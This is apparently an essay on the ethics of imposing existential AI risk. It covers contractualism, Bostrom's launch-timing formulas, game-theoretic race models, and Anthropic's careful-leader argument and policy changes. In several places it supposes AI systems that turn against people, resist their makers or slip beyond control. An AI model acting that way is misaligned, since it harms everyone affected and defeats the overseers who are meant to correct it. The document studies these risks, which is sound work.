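On the outcome view, flying is wrong because somebody is nearly certain to die, but a 10 per cent chance of extinction leaves a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever has a complaint about being killed. The contractualist must either discount the complaint by its probability, as Frick does, or hold that any chance of killing someone is enough to forbid an act, which would rule out almost everything. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and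 the risks they have to live under. On that view, everyone alive can already object to the risk from AI.

Frick's method has its own problem, which Rüger illustrates with a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the one hostage in a weak box or slightly disfigure the 25 in stronger boxes. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her complaint is the strongest and you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, letting the villain kill gives each hostage only a 1 in 26 chance of dying, and everyone's prospects are better than if you let him disfigure the 25. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should make the killing acceptable.

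*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective chance of harm, not by ignorance about whether harm will occur. That could matter a great deal for AI, since much of the estimated risk reflects ignorance. Whether a given training method produces a system that turns against people may already depend on facts that nobody understands. If the method is in fact going to fail, the objective chance of harm to the people it kills was never 10 per cent, even if that was the estimate.

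Another question is whose attitude to risk to use. Scharding (2020) objects that cautious people could reasonably reject the thresholds that a probabilistic contractualist sets. Parents can choose between vaccines according to their own tolerance for risk, but everyone on Earth has to bear the same risk from AI.

### Risk as a wrong in itself

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk affects people's interest in autonomy even if no harm follows. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, which disputes his idea, summarises it as the claim that people need enough safe options from which to plan their lives. Someone who lays traps where you might walk takes options away from you, even if you never step on one. Oberdiek accepts that not every risk does this, since a trap in a remote forest takes no options from someone who lives in a city.

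A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, is not convinced that a risk reduces people's autonomy if they don't know about it. AI is an awkward case for both Oberdiek and the reviewer. People can walk around a trap, but no way of life is safe from extinction, so in one sense the company has removed every safe option. Yet people can still marry, change jobs and move house as before, so in another sense it has removed none. The argument is stronger for those who know about the danger and plan around it, perhaps by deciding not to have children. If Oberdiek is right about them, the company has already wronged them, even if the catastrophe never happens.

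### The cost of delay

Inaction can also do harm, because delay leads to deaths. Bostrom (2026) centres his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on this point. He rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

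Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

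Amodei, who now wants to slow AI development, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 or 10. Bostrom cites the essay and adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off therefore has another reason to develop AI quickly.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Waiting costs the lives of those who die in the meantime but gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today, $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, $m_0$ the present yearly death rate (1 in 40) and $m_1$ the rate after success (1 in 1,400). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

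$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 10 per cent justifies no delay, 20 per cent justifies about eight months, and 50 per cent a little over nine years. The reason is simple: in the first year a 10 per cent risk falls by one percentage point, while about 2.5 per cent of people die waiting.

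Bostrom would move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a pause could go wrong in many ways, for instance by exempting the military, driving work underground, or coming so early that nobody supports a second one when it would help. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

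The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would recommend waiting about four years at a starting risk of 10 per cent. The conclusion also depends on leaving out future generations, whom Bostrom had counted in *Astronomical Waste*. A reply to critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes concern for existing people alone as one part of a plausible view, not the view to adopt all things considered.

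But the surgery comparison leaves out consent. A surgeon who thinks an operation would probably save a patient still must not perform it if the patient refuses. Doctors can operate on an unconscious patient by assuming the patient would agree, but most of humanity could be asked. Bostrom shows that the gamble might be good for people, but this doesn't establish that a company may take it for them.

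### An old woman and a child

People also have different amounts to gain. Take a woman of 85 and a girl of 5, and suppose that launching now carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, while ten years of safety work would reduce it to 2 per cent. The woman has a one in five chance of surviving those ten years and the girl has a 99 per cent chance. Success gives whoever is still alive another 1,400 years. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Their chances of reaching the long life are:

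| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 85 | 90% | 0.20 × 0.98 ≈ 20% |
| Girl, 5 | 90% | 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97% |

The woman gains enormously from an early launch. The girl loses seven percentage points, or about a hundred years of expected life, because waiting would make the gamble safer. If the choice were now or never, the gamble would be better for her too, since it offers a 90 per cent chance of 1,400 years. It would be worse for her if the benefits were small. If AI added only five years to the 75 she had left, for example, the gamble would reduce her expected remaining life from 75 years to 72.

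Self-interest would not lead the woman and the girl to choose the same option, so a company can't justify its timing by claiming that everyone would agree if they understood the facts. The woman's agreement isn't evidence that the girl would agree, and the girl is too young to give her own.

Frick's method surprisingly implies that the company should launch. The woman would lose 70 percentage points if the company waits and the girl would lose 7 if it launches, so the woman has the stronger complaint. One can resist this conclusion by distinguishing between endangering someone and failing to rescue them. A surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling stranger, even though the patient who needs it has far more to lose. Launching exposes the girl to a new danger, whereas waiting leaves the woman to die of old age, which the company didn't cause. Anyone who thinks this distinction has no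 moral weight should take Bostrom's argument very seriously. Most people give the distinction a good deal of weight, which seems right when the danger is to everyone.

Bostrom grants that the woman might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but he thinks that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. Häggström, who is 58, reads recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei as making a case for speeding up AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that case "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

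### Polls, laws and licences

Hansson thinks that requiring everyone's actual consent is hopeless even for cars, since any one resident could veto all the traffic in town. If we instead imagine what people would consent to, the answer depends on how we assume they would choose. John Rawls thought that people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it would make the worst position as good as possible, so they would probably refuse a gamble that might kill everyone. John Harsanyi thought they would maximize expected utility, so they would accept the gamble if the odds and the benefits were good enough.

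Opinion polls at least record the views of real people, but they are weak evidence that the public consents to the risk. The answers depend on whether the question mentions extinction, cures for cancer or foreign rivals. Somebody who favours developing superintelligence in general hasn't agreed to let a particular company do it next year at a 10 per cent risk. A national sample also leaves out most of the people in danger, and a majority can't waive a minority's rights by expressing optimism in a poll. Polls are more useful as evidence against a company. If most people refuse the gamble after hearing a fair account of the risks and benefits, the company can't reasonably claim that they would have consented.

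A law carries more authority, because elected legislators answer for it and opponents can campaign to repeal it. Societies largely permit driving this way: drivers must pass a test, insure themselves and obey limits that someone else set. An American law on superintelligence would bind a company only on behalf of Americans, though the risk would fall on everybody, so an international agreement would come closer to consent. It would be a fair way to decide when unanimous consent is impossible, though it still wouldn't be consent, and it may be the most anyone can ask.

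A licence would only be as reliable as the tests behind it. Aviation regulators can draw on long experience of how aircraft fail. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that safety tests could usually tell a clearly terrible AI system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but could not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A regulator relying on such tests could stop some disasters but would have to guess about the rest. Still, a regulator that could refuse a licence would take the final decision away from people who profit from going ahead. Coxon's complaint about a gamble launched from a private company's Slack was largely that nobody outside the company had that power.

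### From the company to its employees

The case that frontier AI companies wrong people by imposing this risk is strong, though someone who thinks failing to rescue people is as bad as endangering them can reasonably reject it. Even if the case succeeds, it doesn't follow that each employee wrongs anyone. Suppose an airline knowingly flies unsafe planes. The executives who order the flights wrong the people on board and on the ground. An engineer who signs a false safety certificate seems to wrong them too, but it's less clear whether the person who designs the seats or the one who books hotel rooms for the crew does. None of these three employees decided that the planes should fly, and the planes might still have flown if any one of them hadn't worked there.

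Researchers at AI companies usually have no vote on whether to launch a model. So even if a company has no right to impose an existential risk on everyone else, it doesn't follow that a researcher would be wrong to work there. Someone who thinks it is wrong also has to show that the researcher would add to the danger or be complicit in the company's decision to impose it.

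## How racing to be first can raise the risk

A researcher who has no vote on a launch still helps the company launch sooner. That seems to add to the danger if a company's effort to be first raises the chance of catastrophe, as the third premise of the argument for declining claims. Defenders of the careful-leader argument can agree that the race is dangerous and still want their own company to win it. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of such races. They choose most of the numbers themselves, so the results don't measure the real risk, but they help show when a faster company makes everyone less safe and when it might make everyone safer.

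### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome depends only on the winner's $s$, which is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

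Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest has a lead of $D$ over the second. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below $s - D$. Overtaking is therefore worth almost $s - D$ to the runner-up, since that would be its chance of success. Holding back is worth $s(1-e)$, because the leader succeeds with probability $s$ and the runner-up values that success at $1-e$. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if

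$$s - D \le s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

So the leader's safety can be as high as $D/e$, or total if $D/e$ is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, but explain it briefly in words instead of deriving it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. With enmity still at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would allow total safety.

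Both teams know the odds, and both have reason to be careful because both lose in a disaster. But the runner-up makes the winner dangerous by staying close. In equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing only its own choice, the runner-up cuts its safety to $(1-e)D/e$, which brings its score level with the leader's. In the first example, that safety level is zero. The leader would like to take more care but would lose the race if it did.

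### More teams, better information and luck

The lead depends partly on chance, because in the model each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that capability matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the average lead in a race between two teams is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. With five teams, the best two tend to be closer together, so the average lead falls to a sixth and the average chance of disaster rises to 83 per cent.

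More surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the formulas give:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or only endanger a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, a close race leads even a strong leader to do so.

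Both findings have exceptions. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. At $\mu = 10$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, the race can be safer if all the teams' skills are public than if each team knows only its own.

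The highest score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. If one side is ahead by $d$ after paying for its precautions, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-m d)}$$

where $m$ is how decisive the race is. A net lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when $m$ is 1 and 98 per cent when $m$ is 20. In a race that depends mostly on luck, cutting corners buys little, so both sides take more care. The formula $D/e$ is what their model gives as $m$ grows without limit, which means the 80 per cent above comes from close to the worst case. Public information is also more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive.

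Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the risk rises if the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. Each side then bears all of the delay from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

### Which company to strengthen

In the public version of the model, an employee's effect on the risk depends on the employer's place in the race. Suppose $e$ is 1, the lead is 0.2 and a very productive engineer adds 0.05 to a team's capability. If the engineer joins the leader, the lead grows to 0.25 and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 per cent. If the engineer joins the runner-up, the lead shrinks to 0.15 and the chance rises to 85 per cent. Joining the third team makes no difference unless it then passes the second. No real engineer would have such a large effect, but the example shows the direction of the effect, which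 is what an applicant wants to know.

This model is probably the best formal support for the careful-leader argument, but it is odd support. It favours capabilities work, which critics of racing most want people to refuse. It also gives all the teams the same preferences, so the leader is safer only because its lead leaves room for more precautions, not because of its character. In this model, a company that is more careful than its rivals but running second would be the wrong place to do capabilities work.

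The advice is hard to follow when two companies are nearly level, because the leader in January may be the runner-up by June. The applicant may also be wrong about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

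A wider gap isn't always safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when countries deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country waits to deploy unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same research, a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile but lowers it when hostility is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game played in an experiment is weak evidence of how a company's board would act, but it does suggest that helping a leader pull away could provoke the company behind it to take more risks.

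Reducing enmity may help more than widening the gap. In the first example, halving enmity did four times as much good as adding the imaginary engineer to the leading team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less painful. It would also help if safety slowed teams down less. If researchers halved the speed that every team gives up for each unit of safety, the leader in the first example could maintain safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

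### If some safety helps a company win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, the paper's LessWrong page, objects that developers may need to take some precautions for their systems to be effective in the real world. For example, few customers would want an AI that deletes their files.

This objection can change the numbers a great deal. Suppose the first half of the safety scale doesn't slow a team down, because the team would have to do that work anyway to produce something usable. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the runner-up now gains nothing by choosing a safety level below 0.5. The leader can choose 0.7 and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to 30 per cent.

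The precautions a company can take without falling behind may not include the ones that matter most. Customers stop paying for a model they find unreliable, but they can't easily tell whether it would resist its makers if it were more powerful. A company that spent six months checking for this might have nothing to show them. So commercial pressure probably holds companies to a minimum standard of ordinary reliability, but to a much lower standard, or none, of protection against loss of control.

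### If there is no finish line

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race ends when somebody wins, and a more capable winner is no more dangerous than a less capable one that takes the same precautions. Both assumptions favour strengthening the leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops them. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the danger can increase as that firm gets further above it.

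In this case, an engineer who strengthens the leader raises the danger directly, while one who strengthens the runner-up might raise it only indirectly, by pushing the leader to go faster. For capabilities work, this is nearly the reverse of the earlier advice. Which view is right depends largely on whether the main danger is a careless winner or a system too capable for anyone to handle. The AI Impacts survey question doesn't distinguish between these two dangers.

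In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end. If the danger is high enough, self-interest can sustain joint restraint but not racing. At intermediate levels either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is low, only racing lasts. Even a low danger builds up over time, since a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster each month comes to about 45 per cent over ten years. Faster progress on safety makes joint restraint easier to sustain, but hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm that works in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

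In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea that developers are safe as long as their AI's capability stays within the range they know how to handle. They argue that racing leaves less time at each level of capability to extend that range, so developers reach every later level knowing less about safety than they otherwise would.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate this loss of time. The paper models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research into stronger AI. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common limit on research, set to maximize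 the companies' own joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If they keep racing but each company has to raise its share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance is still 53.6 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusted the strength of competition until the three companies chose to race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition produces the assumed speed. The figures are best read as illustrating how much an extra four years might be worth if the danger is very high and safety research works.

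Slowing down can also raise the risk. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a model of a given strength in use. If only the second danger existed, and it changed only as researchers learned more, a slower company would be exposed to it for longer. Computing power also keeps growing during a pause, so progress may be faster afterwards. Racing raises the risk only if the safety knowledge people gain from extra time reduces the danger by more than the extra months add to it. That seems likely when companies train systems that nobody understands yet, but it isn't true in every case.

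### Whether rivals would slow down too

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is wrong about the United States and China. It starts from the assumptions of people who want America to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. If so, China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project finished. The AI would also have to improve so quickly that methods of control might not keep up, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones. The paper concludes that a country that understood these dangers would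 prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

They call the result a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is the best reply to racing, but holding back is the best reply to holding back. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability $p$ should do so too if

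$$10p > 2p + (1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above one in nine. That low bar comes from the 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other. Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive that restraint could be stable than that it would be easy to reach.

They also explain why a government might race anyway. Suppose America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if America doesn't build it there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. If a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction (an enmity of 1), America should build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. Someone who cares mainly about human survival would compare the chances of losing control instead. If China's project would be just as likely to get out of control, abstaining leaves a 2 per cent chance of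 that outcome, a tenth of 20 per cent. Building would be the safer choice for America only if the Chinese project were more than 50 per cent likely to get out of control. In Pearl Buck's account, Compton also put human survival first, against a much worse enemy, and said that he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Companies face a similar problem. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses his reply to introduce a model in which the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it, so firms that stop development keep the profits from what they have already built. Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3 per cent if its rival had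 stopped, but would carry a 5 per cent chance of destroying both firms. The firm would do better to stop if its rival stopped too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop. If they find out too slowly, or if neither has much trust that the other is rational, both may continue until disaster strikes.

Some firms may race even when they would prefer that nobody did. Imagine that a firm values winning at −25, because the chance of disaster outweighs the prize, but values a rival's winning at −75, because it would run the same risk without a chance of the prize. It would prefer that nobody build the AI, which it values at 0, but if somebody is going to, it would rather win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms get into this position once there are enough of them. Giving each firm more resources makes AI arrive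 sooner. It can also make the outcome safer if there are fewer firms than that number, but makes it more dangerous if there are more. Skilled workers are a resource, so an applicant's effect on the danger may depend on how many firms are racing.

Dziuda and her co-authors disagree with Gan about how much one company could achieve by holding back. According to UChicago Harris (2026), they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies.

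In the two-team race from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader would lose but reduce the risk if it could publicly bind itself to total safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 again, the runner-up could then win with safety just below 0.8 and would have no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to about 20. The leader won't do this, because with enmity of 1 it regards the rival's success as worthless, but somebody who only wanted the AI to be safe would want it to. The result depends on the runner-up being as willing and able to use precautions as the leader, which a defender of the careful leader would deny. The result would also fail if a third team were close behind the second, since those two would then race each other.

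### The most optimistic actor decides

The problem would remain even if everyone were unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take some step that affects everyone, such as releasing a dangerous discovery. All of them want only the common good, and each acts on their own judgement of whether the step would do more good than harm. The group will take the step more often than it should, because the most optimistic member can go ahead alone.

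Suppose that building superintelligence now would be a mistake, and each company that could do it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that building it is safe enough. With five companies that judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 per cent, and with ten it is 65 per cent. Real companies read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors probably overlap and the true increase would be smaller. But the number of developers who might misjudge the risk is large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though most of the 72 were presumably far behind the leading projects.

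Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a similar problem in auctions. The winner has offered more than anyone else thought the item was worth, which is some evidence of having paid too much, so sensible bidders bid less. In the same way, a company that alone thinks a launch is safe should ask what the others have noticed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this reasoning to argue that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, since rational people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously.

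Bostrom and his co-authors would go further and have people conform to the group's judgement. The EA Forum's entry on the curse also suggests talking to the others first or agreeing on a procedure for deciding together. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't support their principle. That is a good reason not to require a consensus before anyone publishes an unpopular theory or starts an odd business, but a weaker reason when the mistake would be extinction, because the historical record can't include a mistake that nobody survived.

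The curse applies to applicants in a milder form, because no single recruit can launch a superintelligence. Still, the people who accept jobs at frontier AI companies will tend to be those who think the danger is small or their employer is unusually responsible. If someone is about to accept for either reason and knows equally well-informed people who refused, that is some evidence that they are too optimistic.

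## The defence that a careful company should lead

Anthropic has defended the careful-leader argument in public since 2023, and the best version of it draws on several of the company's documents.

### Anthropic's case

The oldest part of the case is about research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers have to work on the most capable models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how each method holds up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need one to prove it. Ordinary customer access isn't enough, because researchers have to look inside the models and retrain them.

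Anthropic admitted in the same document that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research could bring dangerous systems sooner. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and at first kept it for research. It released the model only after other companies' public models had narrowed the gap with Claude. *The Checklist*, a later text by an Anthropic researcher, puts more weight on keeping up. It calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the first stage of the work, subject to safety constraints that may be "very demanding".

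Anthropic also hopes to change how its rivals behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruiting. When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He claims that Anthropic's example lowers the risk from everyone's models, so that the total risk is lower than if the company didn't exist. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

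Legislators may also listen more to a leading company. In his essay, Amodei asks for a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside each company, and limits on how fast AI may advance, especially when AI is building AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that rules aimed only at frontier companies, which can afford many lawyers, let those companies write the rules and shut others out. His worry about competition is fair, but someone who fears a catastrophe might welcome fewer developers.

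The best-known part of the case, that the more careful company should build powerful AI first, also appears in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic calls building such a dangerous technology "a calculated bet", made on the assumption that it is coming regardless.

The constitution concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic also says it would want to know if Claude turned out not to want to work for the company, and in the same passage it acknowledges that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with its strategy. By Anthropic's own account, someone who turns down a job there because they reject the strategy may be one of those reasonable people.

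These concessions don't refute the argument, which is about what to do in a world that is neither wise nor coordinated. A surgeon in a field hospital may rightly operate in conditions that no city hospital would allow. But the surgeon isn't adding to the shelling, whereas Anthropic is one of the competitors whose rivalry it describes as a constraint, so it is partly responsible for the speed of the race.

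### When the bet pays off

Suppose that without the careful company a rival would lead, with a risk of catastrophe $r$. If the careful company leads instead, the risk is $c$. Its chance of leading is $q$, and its presence adds $a$ to the risk whoever leads, because everyone moves faster. With the company in the race, the total risk is

$$qc + (1-q)r + a$$

This is lower than $r$ only if

$$q(r-c) > a$$

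The company's chance of leading, times the risk it removes when it leads, has to exceed the risk it adds by speeding everyone up.

Say the rival's risk is 20 per cent, the careful company's is 15 per cent, the careful company has a 40 per cent chance of leading, and acceleration adds 3 points. The total is $0.4 \times 15 + 0.6 \times 20 + 3 = 21$ per cent. The careful company really is more careful, and its entry still makes the world one point more dangerous. Changing any one of the four numbers can reverse the result:

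| Change to the example | Risk without the company | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Careful company's risk is 10%, not 15% | 20% | 19% |
| Its chance of leading is 80%, not 40% | 20% | 19% |
| Acceleration adds 1 point, not 3 | 20% | 19% |
| Rival's risk is 25%, not 20% | 25% | 24% |

Nobody knows the true numbers, and surveys of researchers can't establish whether the overall risk is nearer 5 per cent or 10, so nobody can measure a five-point gap between two companies. The calculation is still useful because an applicant can easily go straight from "Anthropic is more careful than the others" to "Anthropic makes us safer", and much more has to be true for the second claim to hold than for the first.

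So far the formula leaves out the Race to the Top. If the company's example lowers the risk from a leading rival by $b$, the condition becomes

$$q(r-c) + (1-q)b > a$$

In the original example, a $b$ of 2 points lowers the total from 21 to 19.8 per cent. Influence on rivals can therefore make the bet worthwhile even when the company probably won't lead.

It also weakens the reason for trying to lead. Amodei says that the Race to the Top works better when the company is ahead but still works to some extent when it is behind, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose the company deliberately stayed behind, with no chance of leading, and its example lowered the rival's risk by only 1.5 points while its presence added only half a point. The total would be 19 per cent, which is better than 19.8. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*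 that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. He thinks this is a poor deal because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate.

Anthropic entered the race years ago, and whatever acceleration it has already caused is past, so someone deciding now should count only what further work would add. That helps the company's defenders. But the formula leaves out Coxon's alternative, a joint slowdown. If a slowdown would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, and one more company racing lowers the chance of agreeing on it from 30 to 20 per cent, that company adds another percentage point of risk, which should be included in $a$.

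### What rivals copied and what Anthropic dropped

The best evidence for the Race to the Top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The company promised to use stronger safeguards for more dangerous models and to hold back any model that was too risky until the safeguards were ready. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) describes the policy as the first of its kind and says that other leading companies followed with their own versions. Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit for this, though not all of it, because governments were asking for such policies at around the same time.

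A copied policy reduces the danger only if it constrains the companies that adopt it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define the fourth level, including warning signs that a model was approaching it, by the time any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. According to Obsolete, Anthropic had by then published broad thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

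A bigger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect and removed the pledge to pause if Anthropic couldn't meet safety standards. In *Core views*, Anthropic had said it planned to commit publicly to building beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet such standards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published risk reports and on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment and policy.

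Anthropic's reason for the change, that pausing alone would help less cautious rivals, follows from the careful-leader argument, and a company that believes the argument is more honest without the pledge. But the change creates a problem for $c$, because the argument needs Anthropic to be safer than its rivals when it leads, and its willingness to stop was one of the main reasons to expect that. A company that will stop only when it is comfortably ahead may be no safer than anyone else in a close race, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

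In his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic's founding case didn't discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He thought that if Anthropic expected to resist that pressure, it needed to explain how.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team before leaving around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he believes that Anthropic began with a sincere premise and that its leaders are altruistic. But he argues that staying ahead became its own justification. Anyone who thinks Anthropic will do more good than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then defend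 a compromise on safety as altruistic too.

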